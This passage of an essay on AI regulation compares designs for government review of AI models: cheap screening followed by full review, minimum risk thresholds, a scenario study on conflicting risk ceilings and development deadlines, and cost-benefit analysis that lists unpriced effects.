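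### A simple screen followed by a full review

Under this design, examiners give every model a short test and study in depth only those with worrying results. The EU code already provides for developers to run light tests throughout a model's development and to assess the model more thoroughly if the results warrant it.

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and a full review costs $10 million per model, including the cost of delay. Reviewing them all costs $400 million. If every model is first screened for $500,000 and ten go on to full review, the total falls to $120 million.

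The screen might clear a dangerous model without full review. Suppose two of the 40 models are dangerous, the screen sends 90% of dangerous models to full review, and full review catches 80% of those it receives. The government would then catch an average of 1.44 dangerous models a year, instead of the 1.6 it would catch by fully reviewing all 40. The saving is worth the extra misses as long as each miss costs less than $1.75 billion. Missing a dangerous downloadable model might cost more than that, so downloadable models should go straight to full review.

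The screen should contain a few quick tests from each severe category, because a screen for hacking alone would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology. Developers will also learn what the screen contains. Fully reviewing a random three of the 30 models that passed would cost another $30 million a year and, with these figures, would find a missed model only about once in sixty years. A cheaper check is to run the screen on models that researchers have deliberately given a dangerous ability and see how many it flags.

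### Minimum standards on a few dimensions

A government could instead set a limit for each severe risk and allow any model that meets all of them. Officials wouldn't have to choose weights, and companies would know what they had to achieve. Outsiders could check the decision if the tests and limits were public. Legislators could also decide which risks justify a limit, leaving examiners to test whether a model meets it.

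Such limits ignore benefits, so a model just over a limit fails however much good it might do. Small differences between scores near a limit may also be due to chance. In such cases, the government could require extra tests or limit access instead of banning every model that fails. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to replace the measure a threshold is based on when that measure stops serving its purpose.

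Two reasonable limits can also be impossible to meet together. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a government that promises to keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the paper's scenario, AI development would take 18 months at full speed, so the limit on delay gives the developer at most 30 months. Without further safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The developer therefore has to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government could not keep both promises under any plan.

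The figures come from a scenario based on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Still, the calculation shows why a government should check whether its limits are compatible and decide beforehand which one to relax if they conflict. Gan reports the services customers lose separately from the risk, so someone has to decide whether the reduction in risk is worth the loss. In the scenario, one plan that only just keeps both promises has an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

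### Money figures with a fixed list of unpriced effects

An agency could publish an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each rule and add a short account of its unpriced effects, using the same list every time. The list might include severe accidents, discrimination, privacy, competition and the effect on small developers. This takes little more work than current practice. Because the list is fixed in advance, an agency can't mention privacy only when it helps the case for a rule it likes.

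The agency should also have to say which of these effects decided its choice. Suppose a rule costs $300 million and has priced benefits of $180 million. If the agency says that preventing severe accidents makes up the missing $120 million, break-even analysis can test the claim. If such an accident would cost $2 billion, the rule would have to lower its probability by six percentage points to break even. Critics can then argue about whether that reduction is plausible, which is more useful than arguing about whether safety is important.

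The main risk is that staff will fill in the list with standard phrases, as the multitask model predicts for anything OIRA can't judge. A short list with a specialist reader for each entry would probably work better than a long one. The list can also omit a new kind of harm, so the agency should be free to add an effect if it explains why and treats it the same way in later rules.
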